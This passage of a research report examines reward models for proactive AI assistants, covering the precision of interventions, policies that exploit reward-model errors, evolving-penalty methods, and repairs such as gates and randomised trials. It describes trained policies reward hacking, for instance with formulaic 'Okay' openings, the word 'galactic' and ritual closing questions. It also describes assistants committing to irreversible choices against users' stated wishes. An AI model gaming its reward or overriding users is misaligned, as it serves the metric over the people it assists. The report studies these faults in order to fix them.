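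Balancing the training data also distorts the predicted probabilities, as it does for comparisons with silence. If half the training examples contained a need but only 5% of real moments do, the predicted odds are 19 times too high. A prediction of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, should then be odds of 9 to 19, or about 32%.

Some apparent false alarms are useful. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) had a person and two language models review 206 false alarms from a system that brings up old memories unprompted. By majority vote, they judged 3% to 12% helpful, depending on the size of the memory store. If 12% of the 95 unwanted interventions were helpful, precision would rise from 33% to 41%, so most interventions would still be unwanted.

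Tang and colleagues recommend reporting the need rate first and counting false interventions per hour. At the rates in the middle row of the table, a coding assistant with 20 chances to speak each working day would send about two unwanted messages and one useful one.

### Why the trained policy needs its own test

A reward model can do well on all these measures and still train a bad policy, because the policy learns to exploit reward errors that tests on existing behaviour rarely reveal.

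If the reward model overrates needless closing questions by 0.3, the error will rarely change the order of a test pair whose scores differ by 1.39. But with β at 0.1, the same error multiplies the odds of a needless closing question by e³, or about 20. A policy that started by adding one to 5% of its replies would end up adding one to 51%.

Published comparisons fit this. In *R-Align* (2026), reward models' accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated only weakly (0.366) with the performance of the policies trained with them, partly because nearly all the accuracies lay between 73% and 76%. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), eight strong reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the paper's benchmark. The policy trained with the lowest-scoring model did best, although all eight policies scored within 1.2 points of each other.

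Developers should test the policy live, because models in the PITCH study timed messages far worse when they couldn't see what came next. Developers should also audit the policy's actions as well as its messages, and compare final outcomes with and without interventions. Tang and colleagues point to work in which an accurate predictor of failure made an agent less successful overall, because interrupting can rescue a failing attempt but can also spoil one that would have succeeded.

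### Penalties that change during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) compares training on a reward model alone with a method that looks for the reward model's errors during training. In one task, the policy wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scored it. In the other, the policy wrote short stories. This evidence comes mostly from the middle of conversations.

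Their method, Dynalize, changes the reward to

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

Every five training steps, a second language model reads 32 recent responses. It looks for flaws in the ones that scored above the average for their prompt, because training reinforces those responses. If a flaw appears in responses to at least two prompts, the model can add a penalty for it, up to one penalty per round. A smaller model checks every new response against the list of penalties, and each penalty stays on the list until no sampled response triggers it.

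Baldo and colleagues trained each policy for 200 steps and graded it on separate benchmarks, which run from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories:

| Training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score near the end | Reward model's score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
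| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the policy that the reward model scored higher did worse on the benchmark. Stopping the counselling run at its best point would have closed 0.30 of the 0.45-point gap between the two methods without extra training, but finding that point requires a benchmark independent of the reward model.

Training without penalties raised the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". When one patient said that praying was all they could do, the policy trained on the reward model alone recited the patient's worries, then asked a question that didn't follow from the remark: whether there was "anything else" they wanted to talk about right then, or whether they would rather keep going. The policy trained with penalties said it was glad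 they had prayer to turn to, and followed up on the remark by asking what they were praying for.

About half of the improvement in counselling came from one of five criteria, whether replies sound natural and unformulaic. The patients were simulated, and the language model that wrote the penalties also judged the results. Two other judges found gains at least as large, though from the same two training runs.

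When Baldo and colleagues trained the policy over several turns with a simulated patient, one penalty targeted ritual endings such as "Anything else you'd like to go over before we wrap?" The reward model saw the policy's earlier replies in this version, but the policy still exploited it.

Retraining the reward model didn't prevent it either. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so. Each new pair contained a high-scoring reply with none of the listed faults and a reply with at least one. Accuracy on test pairs rose from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained on the new reward model still got worse on the benchmark as its reward rose, mostly because of new faults, including curt endings such as "Night."

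Many users of a coding assistant would be happy with the reply "Night." A language model that writes penalties may therefore penalize good restraint, so people should review each penalty that concerns endings. The method also can't detect a fault until the policy shows it.

### When the right choice comes too soon

A reward can also be wrong because it checks the result and ignores whether the user had a say. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested assistants with simulated users who had the same task but wanted different kinds of help. In the travel tasks, the assistant had to choose two things, such as a flight and a hotel. It earned 1 for recording the best option, 0.8 for another suitable one, and 0 for a wrong option or none. Once recorded, a choice was final. This evidence, too, comes from before a task is finished.

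Across 19 models, this reward had a rank correlation of −0.63 with how well the assistants met users' expressed needs. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest reward, 86.6 out of 100, and met 85.2% of needs. GPT-6 Astra scored 44.0 but met 94.0%. The quality of the recorded choices varied little between models, so the reward mainly measured how often an assistant committed to a choice.

Much of the conflict came from one type of user's need for a brief reason and a chance to respond before an irrevocable selection. Removing that need weakened the correlation to −0.27, while removing any other left it between −0.60 and −0.73. Assistants received an average reward of 50.2 when they met the need and 69.1 when they didn't. But among conversations where they recorded both choices, those that met the need scored higher, 95.2 against 90.9. Waiting for an answer therefore left more choices unrecorded but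 didn't make them worse.

These results are uncertain because they come from only 19 models. The 95% interval for the correlation of −0.27 runs from −0.69 to 0.24, and the interval for the change also includes zero. Deng and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say that their rules built in the conflict by making every choice irreversible. GPT-6 Luna played the users and judged whether assistants met their needs, so results with real travellers might differ.

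Individual conversations show the problem more directly. Gemini 3.7 recorded a rental car that the user had asked to keep provisional, and got full reward. GPT-6 Luna postponed a choice, as the user wanted, and got no reward. Kimi K3 asked for confirmation, recorded the car and succeeded on both measures. Deng and colleagues used the reward only for grading, but training on it would favour recording a choice against the user's wishes over postponing it as the user wanted. For the coding assistant, a reward for correct extra tests would similarly favour adding them before the user could object.

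### Repairs and their costs

| Repair | Fault it addresses | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add comparisons with silence | Messages score too high or too low against silence | Judgements from people who know the user's situation | Errors that only training brings out |
| Cross timing with content | The reward confuses a late message with a long one | Several versions of each message to label | Whether to send anything, unless silence is included |
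| Edit the trained reward model | A general preference for length or confidence | Possibly some accuracy | Faults that depend on the situation |
| Add a separate gate for speaking | Too many or too few interventions | Another model to train and calibrate | Poor messages |
| Let each user adjust the gate | One threshold for people who differ | Effort from users, and little data on each | Users who never change the setting |
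| Run randomised trials | Acceptance that doesn't reflect benefit | Some badly timed messages, and long waits | Harms too rare to measure |

New pairs should target the faults found in testing. A method from He and colleagues leaves the preferred response alone and adds the unwanted feature to the rejected one, so the reward model has to prefer the better response even though the other one has the feature. A timing version would label silence as better than a long, friendly offer made while the user is reading. Developers must balance such pairs with others where speaking is right, or the reward model may learn to prefer silence everywhere.

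Editing the reward model avoids new training. Its last layer multiplies an internal description of the response, h, by a set of weights, w. Liu and colleagues find the direction C in which h changes with a feature such as length, then subtract part of the weight along it:

new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

At λ = 1, the weights no longer respond to changes in that direction. The researchers choose the λ that changes scores most without reducing accuracy by more than a fixed amount. Combining several such edits raised average accuracy across five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests of bias. However, Fein and colleagues found that a similar edit worked for length and expressions of uncertainty but not for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Timing may be as hard to correct this way as sycophancy, because the same words can be right at 5:20 and wrong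 at 5:00.

A separate gate tests whether the best available message is worth sending, for instance by estimating need and acceptance separately, as Fu and colleagues do. Developers can then change the gate's threshold without retraining the policy. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces recall from 95% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%. If the user needs help at 50 of 1,000 moments, the assistant makes 30 useful interventions and 9.5 unwanted ones. Precision rises from 33% to 76%, but missed needs rise from 2.5 to 20.

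Which threshold is better depends on how the reward weighs useful messages against unwanted ones. If a useful message adds 0.75 and an unwanted one subtracts 0.25, the stricter threshold scores 20.1 and the looser one 11.9. If those values are 0.9 and 0.1, the looser threshold scores higher, 33.3 to 26.1. Developers should therefore publish results for a range of thresholds, not just the best one.

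Individual settings let users choose between such thresholds. Developers can start with settings for groups of users if they have too little data on each person. In the Twitter notification experiment, O'Brien and colleagues found that some versions of their system worked less well for two types of user, and suggested tuning it separately for each type.

None of these repairs shows whether a message helped. A micro-randomised trial can test this by choosing at random, at each suitable moment, which intervention to make or whether to make any. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) randomly assigned students a type of reflection, with or without AI feedback, after each practice session. The trial is unusually close to post-completion behaviour because it randomised what followed a finished exercise.

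Without feedback, students wrote more when they reflected on particular utterances than when they reflected on the whole session, but they didn't rate the exercise as more useful (the estimated change was −0.55 on a seven-point scale, with an interval from −2.18 to 1.08). When AI feedback was added to reflection on particular utterances, students wrote more and rated the exercise 1.29 points more useful. The usefulness estimates are rough because students gave ratings after only 91 of 171 sessions. Still, a reward based on how much students wrote would have favoured both versions.

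For the coding assistant, a trial could randomly choose between making an offer now, making the same offer tomorrow, and staying silent, within limits the user had agreed to. Developers could then measure whether the code still works, how long users take to get back to other work, and whether they later think the message was worth reading. But if the same user gets all three, it's hard to tell which one led them to mute the assistant a month later. To measure that, developers have to assign different users to different policies and keep each user on the same policy.

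Such trials are slow, and shorter ones usually lead to the same decision. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from experts at 15 online platforms. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Reversals were more common when a change affected the quality or relevance of what users saw, as a timing reward does. When Facebook began to send only relevant notifications, people at first spent less time on the site, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group. A two-week trial would have given the wrong result for time spent, which doesn't itself show that users were better off.
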